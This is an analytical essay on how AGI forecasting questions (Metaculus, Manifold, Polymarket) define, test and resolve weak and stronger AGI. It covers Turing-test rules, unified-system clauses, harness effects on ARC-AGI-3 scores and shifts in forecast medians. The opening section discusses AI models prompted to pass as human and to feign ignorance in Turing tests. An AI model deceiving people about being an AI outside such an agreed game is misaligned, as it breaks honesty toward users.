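A system that could do everything an ordinary person can would still fail a Turing test if it admitted to being an AI. Laboratories generally train their models to be honest, including about being AI. Li and colleagues found that speech systems often mentioned that they were assistants. The researchers had to instruct some systems not to reveal this, and discarded the recordings in which they still did. On Manifold, one trader argued that nobody would ever train an AI to lie as well as Kurzweil's bet requires, so Kurzweil should lose by the letter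 of the rules.

The system must also hide what it knows. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* recounts that Steve Worswick, who created Mitsuku, thought "no idea" would be the more human reply to someone asking for the population of Norway, though neither intelligent nor useful. In Jones and Bergen's results, judges who said they had picked someone for *not* knowing something were among the most accurate. Jones called the test "a game about lying" for the models, and Bergen said they won by making the kinds of mistakes a person would make.

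One reply is that pretending is part of what the test measures. Turing's judges look for any difference between the machine and a person, so a machine has to model how people talk, what they know and what mistakes they make in order to pass. The trader who thought Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules argued similarly that the test is biased against machines on purpose, so that a pass leaves no room for doubt. This justifies treating a pass as impressive, but not treating a failure as evidence that a system lacks general ability. If capable systems keep failing because they don't pretend well enough, a question that resolves on a pass will give too late a date.

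Honesty training has been less of an obstacle than that trader expected. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, both ordinary commercial models, successfully played a human when prompted to. Playing a part in a game whose rules everyone knows is also different from deceiving a customer, and Kurzweil and Kapor's rules explicitly allow both the humans and the computer to invent their life stories. A laboratory could still train its models to refuse such a role, and the 2020 question has no provision for a system that refuses but is capable of passing.

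A new forecasting question could avoid the problem by having judges look for questions that an ordinary person answers sensibly and the system does not, rather than asking them which participant is human. The system could then admit to being an AI and give the population of Norway without failing the test. Other people would assess only whether each answer is sensible, without being told who wrote it. Judges could still ask adversarial questions for two hours and use photographs and recordings. However, the test would give up Turing's simple rule, and somebody would have to decide what counts as a sensible answer.

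## Requiring one system to pass every test

The best evidence on the four tests in the 2020 weak AGI question comes from four different models. GPT-4 scored above the SAT threshold in 2023, GPT-4.5 persuaded most judges in five-minute chats that it was human, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 90% on WinoGrande, and GPT-6 Astra played through three levels of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question requires a single system that can pass all four tests, so a resolver could not use these results to resolve it even if they accepted all of them.

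### What "and" does to the odds

A program can excel at one test and fail at everything else, as chess programs showed decades ago. Requiring passes on several different tests rules out such a specialist. But unless a single system must pass them all, the tests would measure what the whole industry can do. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares models on indexes compiled by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, while Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. A question that took the best score on each test would credit AI with a combination of strengths that neither model had.

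Each added test also lowers the chance of a pass. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of passing each of four tests by some date. If the tests are independent, so that passing one says nothing about the others, the chance of passing all four is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656, or about 66%

If a system has a 90% chance of passing each of four tests, and always passes all of them or none, its chance of passing all four is also 90%. If it never fails more than one test, the four 10% chances of failure add up, and its chance of passing all four falls to 60%, the lowest possible. If the tests are independent, it needs about an 84% chance on each to have a 50% chance of passing all four.

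The chance of passing all four tests usually lies between 66% and 90%, since a better general model tends to improve at most things. If any system that passed one test always passed the other three, the four tests would provide no more information than one. A question writer who chooses less similar tests makes a joint pass stronger evidence of general ability, but forecasters should then expect to wait longer for it.

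Forecasters can easily be too optimistic if they estimate the chance that *some* system will have passed each test. Even if that chance is 90% for each of the four tests, the chance that one system has passed all four could be well below 60%, because a different laboratory's system might have passed each test.

A system must pass every test, so it qualifies only when it passes the last one. If it passes three in 2024 and the fourth in 2029, weak AGI arrives in 2029, however odd the fourth test may be. One trader in Manifold's market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 bet on No for just two reasons, the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* says the question has seemed "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Agent57 both appeared. But GPT-3 produced text and Agent57 played Atari games, and neither could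 do both, which illustrates why the question requires a single system.

### What "unified" means

The question gives brief examples of what a unified system can do, such as explaining an exam answer or commenting on its own play. According to the copy in Our World in Data, the purpose is to exclude a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above". The author wants "a single system applicable to many problems".

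In 2020 these examples excluded the leading Atari programs, which could not use language. The examples are much easier to satisfy now that any leading chatbot can discuss an exam answer. Discussing an answer doesn't prove that the same system produced it, because a developer could connect a chatbot to a separate geometry solver and the chatbot could explain the solver's steps. According to its wording, the clause is not really meant to require "introspection", so the explanation presumably need not be a true account of how the system reached its answer.

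A resolver could learn more if the tester interrupted the system with questions. During the game, the tester could ask what the system plans to do about the next skull and then watch whether it does that. A chatbot that only narrates another program's moves would struggle to predict them. In the exam, the tester could change one number and ask which steps of the solution change.

### Training one network for just these tests

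A developer could take an existing language model and train it further on SAT problems, pronoun puzzles, human conversations and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A single network would then handle all four tasks, with no separate component for the game, and it could still explain its exam answers. This model would satisfy the question's wording without being any better at a fifth task. It might be worse, because narrow training can damage a model's other abilities.

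Defenders of the question reply that its tests are deliberately different. They argue that a single system that could hold a conversation, resolve pronouns, do mathematics and learn a video game would be general enough to do many other things.

The critics are right that the clause, as worded, does not restrict what a developer may train on. Under the original SAT criterion, training on other mathematics problems was "fair game". The UNICORN system's WinoGrande score shows that such training works for a single test. Such training can also be unintentional. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes Google's Gemini 3 solving one of the foundation's earlier puzzles, in which numbers stand for colours. The model used the correct colour for each number although the prompt had not given the code, which suggests that it had seen many such puzzles in training.

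The conversation test supports the defenders' case. Judges can raise any subject, so a developer who trains a model for 25 minutes of informed questioning has to prepare it for nearly everything people talk about. The model would be broad even if its developer didn't intend that. But a conversation, a pronoun test and a mathematics exam are little evidence of whether a system could learn a second unfamiliar game. Only the Atari game tests that kind of learning, and a developer can train a system for one game. Passing all the tests would therefore be good evidence of broad ability with language, but much weaker evidence of an ability to learn new things.

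Success on tests also doesn't guarantee success at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong describes how Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two models at the top of its general benchmark index. The weak AGI question doesn't require a system to be a good employee, but the result is a reason not to assume that a system can do everything its test scores suggest.

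A question writer can reduce the problem by adding a task that nobody can train for, such as one that a panel chooses after the developer has submitted the finished system. The ARC Prize Foundation similarly keeps 110 of its 135 ARC-AGI-3 games private and designed them to differ from the public ones.

### What counts as one system

The "unified" clause dates from when an AI system was usually a single program. Developers now combine models, tools and saved code in ways the clause's author could hardly have foreseen.

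**A model with tools.** A language model that uses a calculator, a search engine or a Python interpreter should count as one system, because these tools serve many tasks and the model decides when to use them. A ready-made program that plays *Montezuma's Revenge* is the kind of specialised part the clause excludes. A useful check is whether the tool could pass the test without the model, though outsiders can't always apply it. The ARC Prize Foundation gives models no tools in its official tests, but the *ARC-AGI-3* paper acknowledges that a model may use tools of its own behind the company's interface, where testers cannot see them.

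**A model that writes its own game-playing program.** ARC Prize (2026) awarded first place in a mid-year contest to The Duck, in which a small language model plays unfamiliar games by writing and running Python code. The model and its program should count as one system if the model writes the program during the test and could write another for a different game. Each program is highly specialised, but the model supplies the general ability. The pair may still break the rule on standard controls. If the developer supplies the finished program in advance, the two should not count as one system.

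Models vary greatly in how well they build the software they use to play games. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, had models build all of this software, use it on five games and revise it twice. Across 27 such attempts, performance ranged from zero to nearly perfect. Gains were larger on the five games than on games the researchers had held back, so a program may be narrow even when a general model wrote it.

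Several copies of one model working together can reasonably count as one system. For example, the agent in Karten, *Continual Harness*, can create and run helper agents while it plays. But a coordinator that sends exam questions to a mathematics model and games to a game model is much closer to four separate specialist systems.

Some published scores already combine models. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, repeated any game that scored below 80 with Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score for each game. Neither model achieved the resulting 98.98% alone. Their 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to defend as one system's score because they repeated the weak games with the same model at a higher reasoning setting, though it still benefits from a second attempt at those games.

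The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists three versions sold under the name GPT-5.6: Sol, Terra and Luna. If Sol passed the exams and Luna passed the game, OpenAI could advertise that GPT-5.6 had passed every test, although neither version had. A question should therefore identify the system by its exact version and weights. Changing the reasoning setting between tests seems acceptable, because it is like giving a person more time to think, but the developer should report the setting used for each test.

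### How the harness changed Astra's score

Whether a system passes can depend on its harness, even when the weights are identical. ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest example so far. It consists of simple turn-based games on a grid of coloured squares, with no instructions or stated goal, so the player must work out the rules by acting.

The score for each level is the number of actions a strong human player needed divided by the number the system needed, squared. A system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. Later levels count for more. When the benchmark opened in March 2026, the best official score was 0.5%.

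On 3 September, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with a harness called Standard and 99.9% with one called the Provider Adapter. Both harnesses let the model see the game and choose its moves, but they differ in what it can remember.

- **Standard** sends the model a plain-text record of the game and its own visible replies. It discards the private reasoning that the model produces before each reply. When the record grows beyond 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest turns. The model can keep notes by writing them in its replies.
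- **Provider Adapter** sends the model's earlier private reasoning back to it with each request, in the company's own format. When the record grows too long, the harness replaces the older turns with a summary, which developers call compaction.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

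ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The two headline scores come from different rows. At the same "high" setting, the gap between the harnesses is 45 points instead of 37. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to none. If the model produced little or no private reasoning at that setting, keeping that reasoning can't explain most of the gain.

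Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, had another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, play four of the games while changing the harness one component at a time. The average score was 9 with the Standard harness and 63 when the harness summarised old turns instead of deleting them. It fell to 36 when Lencevicius removed the prompt's invitation to take notes, then rose to 72 when the harness also kept the model's reasoning. Losing old turns therefore seems to explain much of the low score with the Standard harness. The evidence is thin because each average uses one run per game, and two runs of one game with the same harness scored 58 and 18.

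Lencevicius also ran a larger experiment in which a model needed a fact from earlier in a task. With a harness that deleted old turns, the model was right in all 200 trials when it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 of 200 when it could not, about the same as guessing among the ten possible answers. For the 2020 question, memory settings should therefore hardly matter for a pronoun puzzle, which fits in one prompt, but they could determine the result of a long game or conversation.

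The foundation favors a plain harness because a more elaborate one can contain its designers' intelligence. In the foundation's early testing, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built after studying a few public games. On another game, it scored 0% with and without that harness, so the researchers' strategies had not made it generally better.

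That is a good reason to exclude game-specific advice, but the Provider Adapter contains none. OpenAI uses the same memory settings in its products for every kind of task. A question about an "AI system" should probably allow these settings, because the system people use includes its memory. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, though its deletion of old turns is also a design choice.

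The question has to name the harness, whichever one its author prefers. If a question had set a pass mark of 90% on ARC-AGI-3 without naming the harness, Astra would have both passed and failed on the same day. OpenAI gave only the higher figure at the start of its launch post, and Constantin found news outlets comparing that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The choice of harness still mattered in December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) lists the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% with the adapter but 70.3% with the Standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

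A question that requires a unified system should also require the same harness for every test, apart from the connections needed to show a page or move a joystick. Otherwise a developer could specialise the harness instead of the model by writing different strategies into it for each test.

### The model car in the stronger AGI question

The stronger AGI question, which Matthew Barnett wrote, combines a two-hour conversation with three other tests. Two of them, the MMLU exam and the APPS programming problems, need only a computer.

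The older wording in Manifold's copy required an average of 90% on MMLU and at least 75% in every subject. By March 2026 the minimum for each subject had been dropped, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. Under the old rule, a faulty answer key in one subject could have blocked a system that did well in all the others. With only an average required, strong subjects can make up for a weak one.

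In the remaining test, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. Testers may give it suitable robotic hands, but it must control them without human help. It needs only one satisfactory demonstration to pass.

The toy car test can delay when a system meets the whole definition. Suppose the other three tests each have a 95% chance of being passed by 2029 and the car test has a 40% chance. The overall chance cannot exceed 40%, and it is about 34% if the tests are independent. Further progress in conversation or programming would barely change it. A laboratory with an excellent language model might also have no robot and no commercial reason to buy one and train it for this task.

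The "unified" clause requires the system to be able to report its progress and identify objects while it builds. A developer might use a language model to read the instructions and a separate network to move the fingers. By the check for tools above, this should count as one system if the second network can make many kinds of movement but could not build the car without the language model. A network trained only to assemble this Ferrari should not count.

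One reason to include a physical task is that people often use their hands to do unfamiliar things, and a machine that cannot may lack an important part of ordinary human ability. But a person who has never been able to use their hands can still have general intelligence, and a system without hands could do a great deal of office work and science. An author interested in both physical and non-physical ability could ask two questions, one with the car task and one without. Letting a system pass any three of the four tests would also allow it to qualify without the car task, but it could then skip the conversation instead, which covers far more than the other tests.

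## Deciding whether the question has been settled

The 2020 weak AGI question could stay open for years even if a system can pass all four of its tests, because somebody has to show that the system can pass them. No evidence published by early December 2026 shows this for any system, although two of the tests would probably take no more than an afternoon to run.

### From a demonstration to a recorded date

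The full text of the question, which Our World in Data reproduces, gives two ways to settle it without a dispute. One is a "direct demonstration", in which a system passes the tests. The text doesn't specify who must run them, so a hobbyist's result can count as much as a laboratory's. The tests can also take place at different times, as long as the resolver can tell that the same system passed them all.

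The other is a "confident credible statement" by the developers that an existing system can satisfy the criteria. An outside expert's opinion that GPT-6 Astra would pass is not enough, and neither is a company's promise about its next model. Credibility is hard to judge because the text doesn't explain what makes a developer believable. A company that had never tested its system on the Atari game would have little basis for confidence, so to make a credible statement, it would probably need to have run much the same tests in private.

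If people disagree about a system, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses "in good faith" vote on it, and any two of the three can decide. The rules don't define how much disagreement triggers a vote. They also name no replacement for Anthony, although the question can stay open until 2200. Metaculus' administrators would presumably step in.

The recorded date is the first date on which someone publicly described the system "and its capabilities" in a talk, press release, paper or similar report, even if the panel rules later. Suppose a team tests Astra in February 2027 and publishes the results in March, and the panel accepts them in May. The recorded date is 3 September 2026 if OpenAI's launch post counts as the description, but March 2027 if the description has to cover the abilities in the criteria. The wording favours the earlier date, because it refers to a system "subsequently judged"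 to qualify, which means nobody had to know that it qualified when it was described. The argument for the later date is that a launch post that mentions neither pronouns nor Atari games hardly describes the relevant capabilities.

Those six months could affect other forecasts. Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median forecast from 357 forecasters is about 28. If that question takes its starting date from this one, choosing the earlier date would add six months to the answer without any change in the technology.

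### Who would have to run the tests

Nobody is responsible for testing whether a system qualifies. When GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, a commenter on *Is weakly general AI already possible?* wrote that if OpenAI could already build a qualifying system, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when anyone would find it worthwhile to build one. The commenter doubted that GPT-4 could pass the conversation test, since a judge could expose it by suggesting a board game. Another commenter thought the other criteria were relatively easy, and found it funny that a text-only system might fail just because it couldn't play the Atari game.

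The work differs a great deal from one criterion to the next:

- **Language:** One programmer with paid access to a model could put the WinoGrande questions to it. The answers to the main test set are private, so the programmer would need the researchers' help with the marking, or would have to use the smaller set of 1,267 questions.
- **Mathematics:** Someone has to scan a paper SAT from the right years, send the model nothing but the page images, and convert the number of correct answers into a score using the table for that exam.
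- **Video game:** Someone has to build a harness that sends only the picture and accepts only joystick moves, then keep a log of rooms and frames. The run itself could take days or weeks if the model stops to reason.
- **Conversation:** An organiser has to find well-informed judges and human participants, pay them, and prompt the model to pass as a person.

Even the conversation test is not very expensive. A trial with 100 judgements, each based on a 25-minute session like those in the Loebner finals, would need:

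100 × 25 minutes × 2 people = 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours of paid time

A university could afford that, and an AI company could afford it easily. The larger obstacle is that nobody has a reason to do all four jobs. A psychologist can publish a long Turing test but gains nothing by adding an old SAT exam, and an enthusiast who gets a model to finish an Atari game doesn't usually have a panel of judges. OpenAI could do everything itself, but a good SAT score would no longer bring it any publicity, and it may not want to advertise that its product can convince experts that it is human.

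If testing is slow, the developer may also withdraw the model before the tests are finished. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before Jones and Bergen ran their 15-minute trials. They were able to substitute GPT-5, but a tester for the weak AGI question can't change models partway through.

The rule on dates only partly corrects for late testing. Suppose Astra could already pass all four tests in September 2026, but nobody runs the full set until 2028, when the tester picks the newest model. The recorded date would then be when someone first described the newer model. To recover the 2026 date, someone would have to test Astra as well, if OpenAI still offered it. Forecasters on this question are therefore partly predicting when somebody will run the tests, and on which model.

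### What happened when the Loebner Prize ended

The conversation criterion refers to a contest that no longer exists. The last Loebner final in the traditional format took place in 2018. In 2019 the organisers let members of the public chat with the programs, knowing that they were programs, and then the contest stopped. No program had won the silver medal. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, the loss of the yearly results is regrettable as well as the loss of the prize, because progress in the finals would have shown how far the best chatbots were from silver.

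Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened on 24 September 2021, two years after the last contest. Its five forecasters gave a median date of July 2031. The question was due to stay open until March 2025, but Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous on 27 October 2021. The obvious explanation is that the contest had ended, though Metaculus' reasons are not known. Under Metaculus' current labels, the question would probably count as Annulled, because there was no doubt about the facts.

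Other questions that depended on an event or test seem to have failed in the same way. On Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, 72 forecasters gave a 33% chance of significant progress, and the question resolved as Ambiguous. The 2018 contest presumably never took place, since researchers held only one Winograd contest, in 2016. Metaculus' *Will a 'Turing Test' for plant-based meat be passed* (2021) applied only if someone conducted such a test by April 2023. It drew 162 forecasters, but Metaculus annulled it, most likely because nobody ran a suitable test.

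The 2020 weak AGI question avoided this problem because it requires a test "of the type" that would win the silver medal. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing test?* has a more explicit safeguard. It depends on the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor on the website Long Bets, "or an equivalent test if Longbets no longer exists". If the result is still ambiguous, Manifold's moderators may decide it by consensus or cancel the market. The drawback of such wording is that a resolver must decide what counts as equivalent instead of looking up who won a medal.

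That decision could have determined the outcome of "Will the 'silver' Turing Test be passed by 2026?" In December 2024, the Metaculus question was closed to forecasts but not yet resolved. No record of the outcome has been found. If the resolver insisted on something close to a Loebner final, the answer should have been No, since nobody is known to have held one. A resolver who accepted five-minute chats as equivalent could have ruled Yes based on the GPT-4.5 result from 2025. The 41 forecasters on another Metaculus question, about how many years will pass between the silver Turing test and AGI, would also need that ruling.

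### The Manifold markets whose creator left

The person responsible for resolving a question can also leave before it is settled. A Manifold user called RemNi created 25 linked markets on whether AGI would arrive before various dates, the latest being 2048. The description defines AGI as AI that can learn and use its intelligence on many kinds of problems, as a person can. RemNi told a trader that no clear set of criteria seemed right yet, and promised to follow the general consensus or write a list of criteria. RemNi then deleted the account without adding a list.

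In the discussion under Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, the moderator dreev suggested copying another market's resolution so that traders would at least have someone to question. The first candidate was Manifold's market on a long, adversarial Turing test, which was well known because the site's AI countdown clock used it. Several traders objected. Some had bet on No because they thought passing a Turing test would not satisfy RemNi. One predicted that real AGIs would fail a rigorous test while impostors passed it, and another that laboratories' efforts to stop their models deceiving people would delay a pass by a year or two.

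The second candidate was dreev's own market, based on the "drop-in remote worker". Most traders who disliked the Turing test preferred it, but one pointed out that RemNi's description also requires a system to learn quickly and from experience. An AI could replace a programmer on one company's code without doing either. Another trader replied that an AI able to do nearly all remote jobs would very likely need to keep learning.

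A third option was to leave the description alone. One trader thought it was clear enough and asked why anyone would change it just because its creator had left. In reply, dreev said that somebody still had to decide what "learns quickly" meant. Cancelling the markets was unpopular too, because it would take back profits that traders had already made.

The moderator, dreev, disclosed having bet heavily on No and expecting the remote-worker definition to be harder to satisfy than the Turing test. Choosing that definition would therefore help dreev's position, although it also seemed closer to what most traders wanted. The disclosure let traders take this conflict of interest into account, but a moderator with no bets would have been better suited to lead the discussion.

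On 2 November 2025, another moderator, Stralor, announced that RemNi's markets would use dreev's as a baseline (Manifold, *Will we get AGI before 2027?*). If the baseline market resolves No for a given year and every earlier year, RemNi's market for that deadline also resolves No. If the baseline resolves Yes, the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty".

The ruling lets the moderators avoid an argument in any year when hardly anyone thinks AGI has arrived. But if the baseline market resolved Yes, the dispute about learning from experience would reopen, with far more at stake for the traders. The baseline market, Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, also describes its definition as "a work in progress". An update in April 2025 proposed using Google DeepMind's scale of AI performance but didn't choose between its "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" levels. According to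 its FAQ, the market will probably resolve the same way as other AGI markets on Manifold, which gives little guidance to markets that are waiting for it to resolve.

The price of RemNi's "before 2026" market had fallen to 1.1% in the last available record. Its final resolution has not been found, but it was almost certainly No. If AGI had arrived before 2026, the "before 2027" market would also have had to resolve Yes, but it was still trading at 3% in 2026. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* stood at 15%. When one trader asked why the price of the "before 2027" market had fallen in 2025, another guessed that people had realised the creator was gone and expected moderators to be more conservative. If so, part of the fall was due to the change of resolver rather than to anything about AI.

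### How Polymarket's token holders settle a dispute

Holders of the UMA cryptocurrency vote on disputed Polymarket outcomes, so the decision doesn't depend on one creator. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that voters stake their tokens, and the losing side forfeits tokens to the winners.

This rewards people for predicting the vote. Suppose a voter gains g by siding with the majority, loses l by opposing it, and believes there is a probability p that most other votes will be for Yes. Then:

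expected gain from voting Yes = p × g − (1 − p) × l

expected gain from voting No = (1 − p) × g − p × l

Voting Yes pays better whenever p is above 50%, regardless of g and l. The truth is not in either formula, but it matters because voters expect each other to look for the true answer, which is usually the easiest one for strangers to agree on. Token holders also have a longer-term reason to vote honestly, because their tokens will lose value if people stop trusting the votes.

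The method works less well when the true answer is not obvious. Traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He wore an outfit that most news organisations at first declined to call a suit, and the voters decided that it didn't count. Later the press began calhis clothes a suit. The voters then had to choose between their precedent and the current reporting, and changed sides several times before settling on No. A menswear writer said the outfit met the technical definition but most people wouldn't think of it as a suit. A system that passes the four weak AGI tests could cause a similar argument.

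Voters can also follow each other to a wrong answer. In February, UMA voters rejected a claim that the United States and Ukraine had made a minerals deal. The agreement was not yet final. In March, traders holding Yes shares tried again while Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting. An employee recommended No with two minutes left, too late to change the vote. Polymarket then switched its recommendation to Yes, apparently to match the result, and the vote ended at 99% for Yes. *Mantic Monday* describes this as the only real breakdown among its examples.

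More often, traders foresee an event and lose because of how the contract describes it. On 3 January 2026, American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, and the US government said it would "run the country". People who had bet on an invasion presumably expected to be paid, but the contract defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Polymarket resolved it No because the operation did not quite seem to have that aim.

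Kalshi, where staff decide how markets resolve, has had similar complaints. One of its markets on the Oscars' television audience relied on figures from a major news source. The New York Times published a number within minutes and a higher, corrected one the next day. Kalshi used the first number, which the contract's wording allowed, and people who had predicted the real audience lost. Such cases are a small share, since Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand. But most of those markets concern things that are much easier to define than AGI.

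The members of Anthony's panel have no stake in agreeing with each other, so they can consider what the criteria mean instead of guessing how a crowd will vote. The panel's weakness is that only three people decide the outcome, and Anthony, who is one of them, chooses the other two.

### A ruling on the 2020 question in December 2026

Metaculus still listed the 2020 weak AGI question as open sometime between May and October 2026, with about 1,800 forecasters, and there is no sign that it has resolved since. In February 2026 the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick posted that leading models had already met several of the question's milestones, according to Blockchain News. Collectively, models have met several, but a panel has to judge a single system. GPT-6 Astra is the natural candidate because it has played through three levels of the Atari game.

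| Requirement | Best public result from any system | Status for GPT-6 Astra | What the panel would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of 15-minute chats | Unclear | A longer test with well-informed judges |
| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.7% on WinoGrande | Likely but untested | A WinoGrande score |
| Mathematics | GPT-4 scored about 700 on the SAT, where 600 was enough in 2016 | Likely but untested | An exam taken from page images alone |
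| Video game | Astra itself finished level 3 | Unclear | A list of rooms, the hours of play and details of the harness |
| Unified system | Leading chatbots can explain their answers | Likely but untested | Evidence that one version of Astra passed every test |

Astra has not been shown to meet any of the requirements. The panel might infer its two exam results from those of older models. This is fairly safe for mathematics, because GPT-4 easily beat the required score and Astra is far stronger at the subject. It is riskier for language, where two leading models of 2025 fell short with their reasoning reduced or switched off.

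The conversation test is the furthest from being decided. Nobody has published a trial of Astra with informed judges, and the short tests that earlier models passed don't show how it would do against people who know a model's weaknesses. For the game, the panel may only need to ask Joey Krug, who ran it, for his records. If they show that Astra visited all 24 rooms in under 100 hours using only the screen and the joystick controls, the panel's members would still have to agree that a model can "learn" a game it may have read about.

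OpenAI could make most of this unnecessary with a confident, credible statement that Astra meets the criteria. It has not made one, so neither undisputed route is complete. A panel that followed the text today should rule that Astra has not qualified.

If the evidence improves, the result could depend on how the panel votes. Suppose all three members accept the exams and the unified system, but one expert doubts the conversation result and the other doubts the game:

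| Member | Conversation | Video game | Does Astra meet all the criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First expert | No | Yes | No |
| Second expert | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on each criterion separately, Astra passes them all by at least two votes to one, but if it votes once on the whole question, Astra fails by two votes to one. According to the text, the panel rules on whether a system "satisfies the resolution criteria", which suggests a single vote, but Anthony should choose the voting method before anyone knows which answer each method would give.

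Wrongly accepting Astra would be a more serious mistake than wrongly rejecting it, because forecasting would stop and the error would be much harder to undo. After a wrong rejection, the question stays open and a later test can still lead to a recorded date of September 2026. The panel therefore has good reason to wait for better evidence, and it could ask someone to run the two exams, since they would take so little time.

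## Reading the dates the questions produce

In June 2025, Metaculus forecasters' median date for the arrival of weak AGI was 7 February 2027. After a year of rapid progress in AI, their median was 23 June 2028. The passing of time could have produced this whole change without any loss of confidence among forecasters.

### How the medians have moved

The 2020 weak AGI question began with about 20 forecasters and a median of about 2050, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. By early 2023 it had 747 forecasters and a median of January 2026. The article gives advances in language models as the likely reason. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives both questions' medians for October 2022. Most of the later figures come from copies of Metaculus' own pages.

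| When | 2020 weak AGI question | Stronger AGI question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Not yet open | The Decoder |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| Early 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| June 2025 | 7 February 2027 | – | Anthony's question |
| September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | – | Anthony's question |
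| Mid-October 2025 | 15 August 2027 | October 2033 | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony's question |
| February 2026 | 20 February 2028 | April 2033 | Metaculus; Longterm Wiki for the stronger question |
| March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | – | Metaculus |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| Between late July and late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |
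| Early December 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 | Metaculus |

Small movements in the median dates mean little. Over a few weeks in October 2025, the median date for the weak question shifted later by two months, while the median for the stronger question shifted earlier by about four months. It is hard to think of news that would both delay the easier milestone and bring the harder one forward.

The large movements are more informative. Forecasters put the two milestones about 15 years apart in early 2022, but only a little over three years apart in the latest figures that cover both. The medians moved sharply earlier after June 2026, but it is unclear whether this was a response to GPT-6 Astra, because the copy showing the new medians could be from before or after its launch on 3 September.

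### Why a median can recede while AI advances

In September 2025, forecasters gave weak AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 10 January 2026, a 50% chance by 16 April 2027 and a 75% chance by 19 May 2030. Suppose 10 January passes, the question hasn't resolved, and forecasters have learned nothing else. They should drop the 25 percentage points they had placed before that date, which leaves 75. The new median splits those 75 points in half, so it falls at:

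25 + 75/2 = 62.5

The new median is therefore the date that used to be the 62.5th percentile, halfway between the old 50th and 75th percentiles. Those two dates are 1,129 days apart, so straight-line interpolation puts the new median at about the end of October 2028. The median has moved a year and a half later without any bad news about AI.

The actual median in February 2026 was 20 February 2028, only ten months later than in September. The passage of time alone could therefore explain the whole delay, and by this calculation forecasters had become slightly more optimistic.

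The calculated date is somewhat too late for two reasons. First, forecasters put less probability on each successive year, so the 62.5th percentile should come before the halfway point. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale of time, measured from mid-September 2025, gives early June 2028. Second, the recorded date can be earlier than the ruling, so a forecaster in January 2026 could still think that a system announced in 2025 might qualify. If they kept 5 of the 25 points for that, the new median would be the old 60th percentile. Both corrections together give late February 2028, which is almost exactly what happened. The 5 points are invented, so the close match is luck, but waiting is clearly a sufficient explanation.

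This is compatible with the principle, stated in passing in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (a post from April 2026), that a rational forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update. The principle holds when every outcome is counted. In September 2025 there was a 25% chance that weak AGI would arrive by 10 January and a 75% chance that forecasters would move their dates later, and the two balance. But people only keep quoting the median while a question is open, so they only see the cases in which it moves later.

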